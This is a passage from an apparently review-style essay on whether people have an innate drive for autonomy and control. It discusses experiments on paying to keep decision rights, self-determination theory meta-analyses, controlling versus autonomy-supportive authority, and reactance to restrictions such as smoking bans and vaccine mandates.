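When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too, so people were not just paying a small fixed amount for entertainment. The premium was smallest when the principal and agent disagreed most about which version was better. If people had enjoyed power over others, it might have been largest in those cases. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* and got very similar results.

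They also had pairs of people play the principal together. In the working paper, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) report that pairs who agreed easily showed little or no premium, while pairs who quarrelled or communicated badly showed about twice the premium of individuals. Perhaps people who talk a decision through notice that they are giving up money, in which case the premium is partly an unexamined habit. But the researchers did not assign pairs to agree or quarrel, and people who quarrel may differ in other ways.

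*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, by Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), examines why people pay to keep the right to decide in this game. In some versions a computer program took the agent's place, so a principal who kept the right neither gained power over another person nor avoided another person's interference. French and Japanese participants still valued keeping the right, and the only motive the researchers could detect was a wish to rely on oneself. This makes it harder to use the premium as evidence about reactance, which typically arises when another person interferes.

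### Two options that are equally good

In all these experiments, a person might keep control because she suspects it is useful in some way the experimenters have overlooked. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, tried to remove every practical reason for keeping it. They first gave each of 1,422 people choices between lotteries until they found two that the person liked equally. Then they asked how much she would pay to pick one of the two herself instead of letting a stranger pick. Someone who values control only for its practical use should pay nothing, since she likes both lotteries equally.

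People paid an average of 67 points to choose, about 5% of a lottery's value, but the median was only 12 points, less than 1%. Just under 54% would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would pay to have the stranger choose. The lotteries were not perfectly matched, but for the half of the sample who chose most consistently, the mismatch accounted for less than 1% of the value, while their average payment was slightly above 5%.

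This is the clearest case of people paying to choose when choosing had no practical value. They may have paid partly because of a rule of thumb against letting strangers decide things for them, which is sensible in daily life because strangers don't know what they like and may not care. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, which has no interests, the average payment fell by half. The rule can't easily explain the other half, but a general habit of choosing could, since people don't usually let a coin decide what they have for lunch.

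There is also no sign that people were paying for autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. The amount they paid was unrelated to their scores on a questionnaire about autonomy in daily life, and to whether they believed that their own actions or outside forces determine what happens to them. But these questionnaires measure how much autonomy or control people think they have, while the payment measures how much they want to choose, so the two could be unrelated even if both concerned the same need.

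### Control that people never use

People sometimes seem to benefit from control without exercising it. David Glass and Jerome Singer reported the best-known examples in *Urban Stress* (1972). Volunteers worked on tasks while loud bursts of noise came at unpredictable moments. The experimenters showed some volunteers a button that would stop the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Hardly anyone pressed it, so both groups heard the same noise. Afterwards, in a quiet room, those who had been shown the button kept trying longer at insoluble puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

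The button gave them perceived control, which was evidently enough to change how they behaved later. But even an unused button has practical value, because a person who has one knows that the noise can't become unbearable. A general ability to foresee and fear bad outcomes would be enough to produce the difference in behavior. The experiments also measured a benefit of control, not a desire for it, since nobody had to give anything up to get the button.

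Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested the idea in a nursing home in 1976. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On another floor, he told residents that the staff were responsible for them. These residents were given a plant that the nurses watered and were assigned a film night. Three weeks later, the residents of the first floor were happier and more active than those of the second.

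Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as statistically significant, but later published a correction saying that they had miscalculated and that the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance. If both groups had the same risk of dying, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven. Other differences between the floors, such as their nurses, might also explain the gap. Even the improvement at three weeks is hard to attribute to choice, because the residents who chose a plant also had something to take care of.

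In a study published the same year, Richard Schulz separated the effect of control from that of predictability. Students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second group could not decide but knew when to expect a visitor, a third had surprise visits, and a fourth had none. The residents with control did better than those with surprise visits or none, but those who only knew when a visit was coming did just as well as those with control. Gorman, Sun and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Choice enhances touch pleasantness* that a person who chooses something may enjoy it partly because she knows what is coming.

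Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back to the home over the following years and found that the residents who had controlled or predicted their visits, and had benefited at first, had declined and were now doing worse than the others. This is weak evidence that losing control is worse than never having had it, which reactance theory might suggest. The residents who had only been able to predict their visits declined too, and they had no control to lose. Each group also had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have made a large difference.

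### The illusion of control

People might also give something up for control because they overestimate what it can do. In a 1975 study, Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were handed. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had picked their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96. Langer concluded that choosing had given people an illusion of control, because it made a game of chance feel like a game of skill.

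The price someone asks for her lottery ticket is a poor measure of how likely she thinks she is to win, because she may have become fond of the ticket she picked or imagined how she would feel if she sold it and it won. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons asked people directly about their chances, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their odds. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that one option was luckier than another, and having a choice let them take it. Someone who thinks seven is her lucky number feels more confident when she can pick it, but the choice didn't create her belief that seven is lucky.

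This makes it less likely that the control premium comes from a mistaken belief that choosing makes people luckier, which would make it a derived preference. Overconfidence accounted for only about a fifth of the premium in the experiment with the shapes (£0.65 of £3.15), and Freundt and colleagues found that people would pay to choose between lotteries with stated odds. Some of those people may have thought they were luckier than a stranger, but Klusowski and colleagues' results suggest that choosing would rarely have made them think so.

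### Choices that people avoid

Some people also avoid choosing. Besides the 27% who paid to let a stranger pick their lottery, Freundt and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 29% of people paid to let a coin decide between two lotteries. In the two-stage task, about 28% of participants behaved as if they gave extra weight to the worst possible outcome. They lost interest in the free option as the consequences of a wrong selection got worse, even though they rarely or never made one.

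Having many options can put people off too. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a shop offered tastings of either 24 jams or 6. About 3% of the people who stopped at the large display later bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one. This effect became famous as *choice overload*, but it doesn't hold in general. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. A later meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare or people didn't know what they wanted.

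A derived preference predicts this pattern fairly well. Choosing takes effort and can lead to regret, so a person who likes choice for its results should avoid it when the effort and regret outweigh the benefits. A dedicated drive could also give way to these, as hunger sometimes does. That explanation works less well for the quarter of people who gave up money to avoid picking between two lotteries they liked equally, because picking took almost no effort and neither pick was a mistake. If all humans have a drive to make their own choices, it must be weak enough for a slight fear of self-blame to outweigh it.

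In 2009 Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar studied a far worse decision, whether to withdraw life support from a newborn. They interviewed American parents, who had made the decision themselves, and French parents, whose doctors had made it. The American parents were more distressed. The two groups differed in many other ways, but volunteers who imagined similar decisions in the laboratory also felt worse when the decision was theirs. They still did not want to give it up. In the healthcare survey that Leotti and colleagues cite, people also cared much more about having choices than about making them. A planner would often have the same preference, because a person who keeps the right to decide can follow the doctor's advice or refuse it if the doctor seems to be wrong.

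## Questionnaires, diaries and deprivation experiments on the need for autonomy

Psychologists who test self-determination theory ask whether people are better off when they act willingly. They rarely ask how much people would pay to decide for themselves, so someone who would gladly let a stranger choose a lottery for her could still need autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense if she did worse without it.

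Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) call something a basic need only if satisfying it is essential for well-being, not merely helpful, and frustrating it makes people more likely to become passive, unwell or defensive. Owning things doesn't qualify, since people may badly want a new car and be no happier once they have it. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviews 60 meta-analyses of research on self-determination theory. Its authors hold that satisfying a basic need must benefit people of every age and culture. So researchers ask people how much autonomy they have, check whether those who report more are happier, and look for groups in which they aren't.

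This procedure could show that autonomy is good for people everywhere, but not that the need for it is innate. Money is useful in most places too. Ryan and colleagues accept that richer people tend to be happier, but argue that money helps by satisfying the three needs. Similarly, someone who thinks the liking for choice is a derived preference could argue that autonomy makes people happier because those who run their own lives usually get better results.

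### Willing obedience and spiteful defiance

Self-determination theorists rank motives by how willingly a person acts, which Deci and Ryan described in 1987 as a matter of degree. If a boy practises the piano because his parents pay him or would scold him if he didn't, his motive is *external*. If he practises to avoid feeling guilty, it is *introjected*. It is *identified* if he thinks that learning the piano is worthwhile, and *integrated* if this also fits his other values. If he enjoys playing, it is *intrinsic*. A boy who sees no point in practising is *amotivated*.

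One common index combines people's scores for these motives:

index = 3 × intrinsic + 2 × integrated + identified − introjected − 2 × external − 3 × amotivation

On scales from 1 to 7, a boy who mostly enjoys playing might score 6, 5, 6, 3, 2 and 1, which gives 18 + 10 + 6 − 3 − 4 − 3 = 24. His sister, who plays for pocket money, might score 2, 1, 2, 5, 7 and 2, which gives −15.

The weights are based on the assumption that the motives lie in this order. If they do, neighbouring motives should correlate more strongly than distant ones. In 2017, Howard and colleagues found that this pattern largely held across 486 samples with more than 200,000 people, although they couldn't reliably tell integrated motives from identified ones.

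Suppose a country makes seat belts compulsory. A driver who wears his belt because he thinks belts are sensible acts autonomously, even though he is obeying the law, and he would keep wearing it if the government repealed the law. A driver who leaves hers off to show that nobody tells her what to do is not acting autonomously, because repeal would remove her reason for leaving it off. She would be acting autonomously if she had a reason of her own, such as an injury that made the belt painful.

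Reactance theorists would count her defiance as an attempt to restore a freedom, so evidence for one theory isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Autonomy also does not require independence, which Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) describe as deciding, thinking or acting without relying on others (for adolescents, mainly their parents). A daughter who asks for her mother's advice and gladly follows it is autonomous but not very independent.

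### Paying people to solve puzzles

In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that rewards and punishments determined what people did (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, *Beyond Reinforcement*, 2019). On that view, paying people for an activity should make them do more of it. Edward Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971) tested what happens after the payments stop.

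In one experiment, 24 students assembled shapes from the pieces of a Soma cube, a popular puzzle, over three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. During every session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long each student kept playing instead of doing something else, such as reading a magazine. Between the first session and the third, the paid students' playing time fell by about 50 seconds, while the unpaid students' time rose by about 28 seconds. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance. In another experiment Deci praised students instead of paying them, and their interest tended to increase.

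Deci concluded that people lose interest in an activity when a reward makes them feel controlled. Other researchers ran similar experiments, and three early meta-analyses, of 45, 16 and 50 studies, supported his conclusion. But in 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the experiments again and found almost no loss of interest. They recommended "abandoning cognitive evaluation theory", the part of self-determination theory that deals with interest. Two years later Eisenberger and Cameron called the effect a myth.

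In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan re-examined the same experiments along with others, and reported that their opponents had left out results, misclassified conditions and copied some numbers wrongly. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) also rejects Cameron and Pierce's conclusion that the effect hardly matters for schools. According to Ryan and colleagues, Eisenberger's group published a reply that still disagreed with the theory but did not contest the errors. This is one side's account, since Ryan took part in the dispute.

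The 1999 analysis gave these correlations between rewards and how much people later chose to do the activity:

| Reward | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Praise | .16 |
| Unexpected payment or prize | .00 |
| Expected, whatever the person does | −.07 |
| Expected, for working on the task | −.20 |
| Expected, for finishing the task | −.18 |
| Expected, for doing well | −.14 |

The correlation of −.07 was not statistically significant. In 2001 Cameron, Banko and Pierce published another meta-analysis, which separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They now agreed that rewards can reduce people's interest in an interesting task if the rewards are expected and depend only loosely on performance. They still denied that rewards for good performance do this. This left a much narrower disagreement than the one over whether the effect was a myth.

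It is less clear that the effect involves a need for autonomy. Mark Lepper and colleagues, who found it in preschool children in 1973, suggested that people work out their motives partly from their circumstances. A child who has drawn pictures for a prize may conclude that she draws for prizes. She could conclude this even if she didn't mind being controlled. The zero effect of unexpected rewards fits both explanations, because people who don't know a reward is coming can neither feel controlled by it nor believe they worked for it.

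### Choosing the colour of the pen

Offering a choice is a more direct way to support autonomy than withholding a reward. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 studies in which some people had a choice and others didn't. According to Ryan and colleagues, choice increased interest (r = .15). If the two groups were the same size and their scores were bell-shaped, a random person from the choice group would be more interested than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. Choice also increased effort slightly (r = .11) and learning hardly at all (r = .05).

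The choices that increased interest most had no bearing on the task, such as which colour of pen to use or what music to play during exercise. This is hard to explain with the simplest kind of derived preference, since the pen's colour doesn't make a puzzle any easier or more useful. It is also hard to explain with self-determination theory. If autonomy means acting in line with one's values, choices about things that matter should satisfy it most, and few people have strong values about pens. Patall and colleagues suggest that small choices let people express who they are. They also found smaller effects when choices took a lot of effort, so trivial choices may increase interest more partly because they are easy. Ryan and colleagues accept that self-determination theory has no specific explanation for the result.

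### Good days and happy people

Most of the evidence that people need autonomy comes from questionnaires that measure both autonomy and well-being. Stanley and colleagues pooled 16 such studies in 2021 and found that people who reported more autonomy also reported more positive feelings (r = .39) and fewer negative ones (r = −.30). The correlations for competence were slightly stronger, at .45 and −.33.

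Such figures are hard to interpret because the same person fills in both scales. Suppose autonomy has no effect on happiness, but some people see everything more positively than others, and this outlook correlates .6 with answers on each scale. The two scales will then correlate at .6 × .6 = .36, nearly the figure Stanley and colleagues found.

Diary studies remove part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. In a 2000 study by Harry Reis, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues, 76 students recorded their mood and the reasons for their main activities every day for two weeks. They felt better on days when they had acted more autonomously than usual. A cheerful temperament can't explain this difference between days, but mood could still have affected the answers, because a student in a good mood may remember going to the library as something they wanted to do.

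Ryan, Bernstein and Brown (2010) contacted 74 working adults several times a day for three weeks and found that people felt better at weekends, partly because they felt more autonomous and closer to others. Comparing weekends with weekdays has the advantage that people's moods don't affect when weekends fall. But people also sleep longer and do less work at weekends, which could explain some of the difference.

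The evidence for a need for autonomy is sometimes weaker in studies that follow people over time. Donald and colleagues (2021) found a small correlation between acting under pressure and antisocial behaviour (r = .16), but it was indistinguishable from zero when researchers measured pressure first and behaviour later.

Another objection is that psychologists have made autonomy a need by definition, since they define needs by their connection with well-being. But a candidate can fail that test, as buying things does. In 2001 Sheldon and colleagues asked students to describe their most satisfying recent event and rate how far it had met each of ten possible needs. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem were the top four, well above popularity and luxury. Self-determination theorists don't count self-esteem as a basic need, so the test can exclude candidates but doesn't by itself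 produce their list.

The word "essential" is harder to defend, because many people seem to do well with little autonomy. If autonomy and positive feelings correlate at r = .39 and both follow bell curves, the proportion of people with below-average autonomy who nevertheless have above-average positive feelings is

1/2 − arcsin(0.39)/π ≈ 0.37.

Some of this 37% must be due to measurement error, and people with below-average autonomy may still have enough. But the correlation alone can't show that autonomy is essential, because it would look the same if autonomy were just one of many things that make life more pleasant.

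A possible answer from Van Assche (2018) is that having little autonomy differs from having it frustrated. A clerk whose job involves few decisions may not mind much, while one whose manager overrules all her decisions may become miserable. If frustration causes most of the harm, the happy people with low scores may be those whom nobody is thwarting. This is plausible, but it makes autonomy less like the water in Deci and Ryan's comparison, since a plant without water dies whether or not anyone is withholding it. Ryan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had yet done a meta-analysis on whether frustrating the needs makes people unwell.

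### Depriving people of autonomy

People can require something without having a drive for it. For example, they require iodine but have no drive to seek it. *Integrating Theories of Psychological Needs-as-Requirements and Psychological Needs-as-Motives* (Prentice, Halusic and Sheldon, 2014) distinguishes needs as motives from needs as required experiences. Sheldon and Schüler (2011) found in four studies that people with a strong motive for competence or relatedness did not benefit more from experiencing it than people with a weak motive. They did not test this for autonomy.

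A drive should get stronger when it goes unmet, as hunger does after a missed meal, so deprivation experiments are a better test of a drive than any correlation with happiness. Sheldon and Alexander Gunz ran three studies of deprivation, one of them an experiment, in *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009). People who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness wanted more of whichever they lacked. In the same year, Van Prooijen found that people deprived of autonomy cared more about whether a decision procedure was fair.

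Rémi Radel and colleagues studied behaviour as well as wishes in *Restoration process of the need for autonomy* (2011). In two experiments, people in a controlling situation became quicker to notice and approach things related to autonomy. In a third, they made more independent judgments. This looks more like Deci and Ryan's autonomy than like reactance, because the participants were not defying whoever had controlled them.

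*Restoration processes after need thwarting* (Radel, Pelletier and Sarrazin, 2012) reports a later pair of experiments. Students in Ottawa took a personality test, and half were told "You are the type who needs to be directed". These students also read that they would end up in a job that required no initiative. Everyone then played Mahjong solitaire, a tile-matching game, for six minutes. Players who got stuck could press a key to reveal part of the solution, but it came as an order to remove certain tiles at once, which they had to obey before going on.

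On average, the insulted students did not press the key less than the others, which they should have done if the insult had aroused a drive for autonomy. In the first experiment, with 44 students, they pressed it 2.63 times and the others 2.45 times. But experienced players and beginners reacted in opposite ways. Experienced players pressed the key less if they had been insulted, and beginners pressed it more. In the second experiment, all 96 students were beginners, and the experimenter told a random half of them that they were very good at the game and the other half that they were not. The insult made the praised students press the key less and the others press it more. The pattern was the same in both experiments, although each of the two reactions was statistically significant in only one of them.

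Radel and colleagues conclude that people try to regain autonomy only when they feel competent, and otherwise give it up, at least for the moment. Their evidence that the beginners still wanted autonomy comes from a word-recognition task. Whatever their skill, students who had read the insult recognised words such as "free" and "choice" faster than neutral words, by 81 milliseconds in the first experiment and 71 in the second, compared with 7 and 13 for the other students. But the insulted students had just read a paragraph about being directed and not liking to make decisions, and reading about a subject makes related words easier to recognise.

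It is also doubtful that the experimenters deprived anyone of autonomy. They told students something unflattering about themselves, and a good player may have avoided pressing the key for help in order to prove them wrong. Pressing it less shows independence, which differs from autonomy because a player who willingly asks for help is also acting autonomously. Radel and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that students chose whether to press the key, and in a preliminary study, students who pressed it less felt they had more choice (r = −.37).

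Longer deprivation may have the opposite effect. In *Restoration process of the need for autonomy*, Radel's group admit that most earlier studies found people turning away from autonomy after losing it, as Deci's paid students seemed to lose interest in the puzzle. They propose an early alarm stage, in which people try to get autonomy back, followed by resignation if the deprivation continues. Their three experiments tested only the alarm stage. The proposal resembles reactance, in which people seem to stop fighting a restriction once they see no chance of removing it. It also makes the drive harder to refute unless researchers say in advance how long the alarm stage should last, because a stronger desire for autonomy would fit the first stage and a weaker one would fit the second.

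Even if people deprived of autonomy clearly wanted it more, that would not show that the drive is innate, since people who run short of money also want money more and notice prices more.

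## Studies of controlling and autonomy-supportive authority

Outside the laboratory, people mostly lose freedoms to parents, teachers, employers and governments. If humans had a drive to be free of other people's authority, they would resent these authorities just for telling them what to do. Self-determination theorists, who hold that people can obey willingly, expect resentment to depend on how an authority behaves.

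*Controlling authority* uses pressure, threats, guilt or rewards, while *autonomy-supportive authority* gives people reasons and choices and listens to them. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) describes the supportive style in terms of observable behaviour. A supportive manager explains why a task matters, acknowledges how the employee feels about it, lets her decide how to do it and avoids words like "must" and "should". According to *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (Howard, Slemp and Wang, 2024), controlling teachers give commands, scold, or show approval only when pupils do well.

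A manager who needs a report by Friday can set that same deadline in a controlling or a supportive way. A controlling manager might say, "You must finish the report by Friday. You should have started it last week, and I'll be very disappointed if it's late." A supportive one might say, "I need the report by Friday because the auditors come on Monday. I know you have a full week, so do the sections in whatever order suits you, and tell me if something gets in the way."

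In 1984, Richard Koestner and colleagues tested a similar pair of instructions on first- and second-grade children before they painted. Some children heard a list of things they had to do to avoid making a mess. Others heard the same rules along with a reason (other children would need the materials) and an admission that slopping paint around can be fun. A third group had no rules. When the children were later free to do what they liked, those who had heard only the rules painted less than the other two groups, which painted about the same amount. So the rules themselves did not obviously reduce the children's interest. But the experimenter who gave the reason also sounded kinder, and the children may have been responding to that.

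### Parents, teachers and managers

Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, pooled 238 studies with 126,423 participants. They distinguish *psychological control*, which includes guilt, threats and the withdrawal of love, from firm but fair rules. For example, a father uses psychological control if he tells his daughter that she would go to bed if she loved him, but not if he sets a bedtime and keeps to it.

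Children whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have greater well-being, such as satisfaction with life and positive moods (r = .30). Those whose parents were psychologically controlling, for example by using guilt or threats, tended to have greater ill-being, such as anxiety, depression and negative moods (r = .26). If scores for control and ill-being follow bell curves, about 58% of children whose parents are more controlling than average also have above-average ill-being. Each correlation remained when the researchers took the other kind of parenting into account (.26 for support and .20 for control), so the greater well-being of children with supportive parents is not due only to those parents being less controlling.

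Bradshaw and colleagues found the same pattern across the regions they compared, but they had too few studies from Africa, Oceania and South America to include those regions. Cross-cultural psychologists disagree about whether the pattern is universal.

Research on students comes closer to measuring opposition than research on depression does. Howard and colleagues pooled 8,693 correlations from 637 samples of students, some concerning teachers and others parents. Students who experienced more controlling behaviour misbehaved more (r = .39), while those who experienced more autonomy support misbehaved somewhat less (r = −.18). The .39 estimate is based on only seven samples and has a 95% confidence interval of .19 to .59.

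Students under controlling authority were also less interested in their work and enjoyed it less (r = −.27), but took part in it almost as much as others (r = −.05, indistinguishable from zero). Many people under controlling authority may do as they are told but dislike it.

The student data also contain evidence that people don't experience all authority as a loss of autonomy. Across 67 samples, students who reported more structure, such as clear rules and expectations, also reported more autonomy support (r = .36). If students minded authority itself, this correlation would probably be negative.

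Slemp and colleagues analysed 881 samples, totalling 443,556 people, from workplaces, schools, families, sport and health care. People whose managers or other authorities supported their needs had much greater well-being and performed somewhat better. But support from equals, such as colleagues and friends, also helped predict whether people's needs were met, even after accounting for support from authorities. Some of what people like about a supportive boss may therefore be ordinary considerate treatment, which they would also like from someone with no power over them. Howard and colleagues found that students who thought an authority supported their autonomy usually also thought it was warm (r = .57), so it is hard to tell which of the two helps them.

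### How children and employees shape the authority over them

About three-quarters of the studies in both the parenting and the student meta-analyses measured everything at one time, so they can't show, for example, whether a son steals because his mother threatens him or she started threatening him because he kept stealing. Only 5% of the student studies were experiments.

As with the questionnaires on autonomy and happiness, some of the correlation may arise because the same person often described both the authority and the outcome. In line with this, Bradshaw and colleagues found no statistically significant link between psychological control and ill-being when outsiders, such as teachers or trained observers, rated the parents. They suggest that outsiders miss subtle forms of control. That is plausible, since a mother can make her son feel guilty with a look, but the correlation still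 depends on the families' own reports.

In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney showed that children influence how adults treat them. They had each mother play and do tasks with her own son and with two other boys, one with serious behaviour problems and one without. Mothers were more negative towards the boys with behaviour problems and gave them more orders, whether or not their own sons had such problems.

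Beliefs about an employee can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Luc Pelletier and Robert Vallerand published in 1996, people supervised someone working on puzzles. The experimenters led some supervisors to believe that this person was working for a reward, and others to believe that the person was interested in the puzzles. The first group of supervisors was more controlling, and the people they supervised then became less interested in the puzzles. Because the experimenters had assigned the beliefs, the loss of interest can't have made the supervisors controlling in the first place. So the influence probably runs both ways, which would mean the correlations overstate how much harm controlling authority does.

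### Control as a sign of distrust

Economists have tested whether people work less for a boss who restricts them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), an agent received 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received double the amount given. The principal could demand a minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount. If agents were purely selfish, they would give only what was required, so demanding a minimum would always help the principal.

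But most agents gave less when the principal demanded a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave up 17.5 on average, compared with 23.0 when the principal left them free. By insisting on 10 points, the principal therefore lost

2 × (23.0 − 17.5) = 11 points.

With a minimum of 20 points, the loss nearly disappeared, because the higher minimum forced more out of the selfish agents.

Agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice. Kosfeld and Falk tried to separate these reasons by having the experimenters impose the minimum, so that it implied nothing about the principal's opinion of the agent. Agents then gave more than when the principal imposed the same minimum. They lost the same options in both cases, so they were apparently reacting mainly to what the principal thought of them.

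*Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), a discussion paper from Jena with almost the same title as the original study, reports three repetitions of the experiment with 364 participants. The results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. The hidden cost disappeared in another version of the game, in which the minimum applied to both players. A rule that applies to everyone implies less distrust of any one person, though players may also have thought it fairer.

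People could still have an innate dislike of being distrusted, which would be useful in a species that depends on cooperation. But this would be a social motive concerned with other people's opinions and intentions, so it would not lead them to object to a door that was locked for reasons unrelated to them.

### Requests, messages and roadblocks

Reminding people that they may refuse can make them more likely to agree. In 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual published an experiment in which someone asked strangers in France for money for the bus. About 10% gave something, compared with 47.5% of those who were also told they were free to accept or refuse. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies with more than 22,000 people found that this *"but you are free" technique* generally worked, though less well when people did not have to decide immediately.

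The phrase doesn't give people any freedom they lacked, since a stranger asking for bus money has no authority over them. Like the postscripts to forceful health messages, it may reduce reactance or just sound polite. If it works mainly by reducing reactance, it is unclear why the effect should weaken when people have time to think. The evidence is also open to question because Guéguen produced much of the early work, and Nicholas Brown and James Heathers have since reported statistical irregularities in several of his papers on other subjects. A journal has retracted at least one of those papers.

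A much larger experiment found only small effects of wording. In a study published in 2022, Nicole Legate and colleagues tested messages about social distancing on 25,718 people in 89 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read either an autonomy-supportive message that encouraged them to think about their own reasons for distancing, a controlling message that was shaming and demanding, or no message. People felt less defiant after the supportive message than after the controlling one, but the controlling message did not make them more defiant than no message did. The controlling message did make people more likely to say they would keep their distance out of guilt, shame or fear of what others would think.

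Neither message changed how much people intended to keep their distance. Most had already been hearing about distancing for months, so one more paragraph could hardly change much. Still, if a commanding tone reliably provoked an innate urge to resist, an experiment this large should have found at least slightly more defiance among people who read the commanding message than among those who read nothing.

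Police can also change their manner without giving people a choice. In an experiment that Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues reported in 2013, police in Queensland, Australia, set up 60 roadblocks to test drivers for alcohol. At half of them, chosen at random, officers followed a script in which they explained that they were stopping cars at random, asked for the driver's views and thanked the driver. Drivers who heard the script rated their treatment as fairer than other drivers did, although both groups had to take the test. But only about one driver in eight returned the study's questionnaire.

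When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied and trusted the police less. MacQueen and Bradford later suggested that the officers resented how their superiors had imposed the experiment on them. A script of reasons and courtesies may not help when the person delivering it doesn't mean it.

### Laws before and after they come into force

Around the beginning of 1972, the county that includes Miami banned detergents containing phosphates because they polluted the water. Michael Mazis and colleagues asked housewives there and in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal, what they thought of these detergents. The Miami women considered them more effective than the Tampa women did. In his book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini writes that some Miami residents drove to neighbouring counties to stock up, and that a few claimed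 to have enough for twenty years.

Reactance theory predicts this result, but ordinary experience could also explain it. If the permitted detergents cleaned less well, the women in Miami had just learned how good the old ones were, while those in Tampa had no reason to think about it. The two groups might also have had different opinions before the ban, since the researchers could not assign women to cities.

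Vaccination mandates have higher stakes because they concern people's bodies. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* describes the worries that mandates could provoke reactance because they directly limit what unvaccinated people may do, and that they could weaken people's own wish to protect their community. Using surveys and two experiments in Germany and the United States, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues found in *Vaccination policy reactance* (2021) that reactance to a COVID-19 mandate could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. This resembles the indirect restoration of freedom in Brehm's theory.

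Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm found something similar in 2016 with a game about two imaginary diseases. When the vaccine for one disease was compulsory, people who disliked vaccination became angrier, and their use of the other, voluntary vaccine fell by 39%.

Angry people may still comply. In 2022 Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that required people to show proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter places such as restaurants. Vaccinations rose in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, and did not clearly change in Germany and Denmark. Some people may have refused vaccination because of the pressure, but in these countries they did not outnumber those who gave in to it.

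*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that opposition to laws is temporary. It analyses existing surveys of 49,674 people and reports six experiments with 4,629 people. In the survey data on workplace smoking bans in the European Union in 2005 and 2006, people opposed a ban more where their government planned to introduce it within a year, and opposition fell considerably in places such as Belgium and Scotland once bans began (British Psychological Society, *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed*, 2025).

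*Why people reject new rules* (2025), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes experiments in which people read about a policy and rated their anger at the government. Half read that the policy was about to start, and half that it had been in force for a year. The policies included a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat, and people were angrier when the tax had yet to start. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* reports the same result for a vaccine mandate with 244 people in Britain and for a motorway speed limit with 809 people in Germany. The result held whether or not people generally supported vaccination or speed limits.

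Granulo and colleagues think that people focus before a change on what they will personally lose, and pay more attention to its benefits for society once it has happened. In an experiment with 600 people about a ban on driving to work, those who imagined a future ban reported a greater sense of personal loss.

The experiments do not show that people get used to restrictions, because nobody had lived under the policies they read about. A German who imagines that a speed limit has existed for a year may assume that a law which has lasted that long can't have been a disaster, or that there is no point in getting angry about it now. The second explanation would fit the laboratory finding that people rationalise restrictions they consider certain. The smoking survey is better evidence that people get used to restrictions, but smokers and bar owners may also have feared consequences that never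 came.

The Miami housewives are an awkward case because their ban was already in force. They may not have lived under it long enough to get used to it. They may also have stopped being angry at the government but still missed the detergent.

### Reasons, legitimacy and habituation

Giving people a reason for a restriction sometimes reduces their anger. In the last of Granulo and colleagues' experiments, 622 people read about a coming ban on driving to work, and those who also read that it would improve health, safety and air quality were less angry. But they may have disliked the ban less because they now thought it would do more good, rather than because they felt it threatened their freedom less.

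How much a person loses from a restriction also matters. In May and June 2020, Knapp, Partington and colleagues (*We’re all in this together*, 2021) had 301 Americans read about how pandemic rules affected either their own freedom or their community's. People under more financial stress showed more reactance, but only if they had read about their own freedom, as one would expect if they were partly angry about lost income. The participants were mostly women from California, so the result may not hold for other groups.

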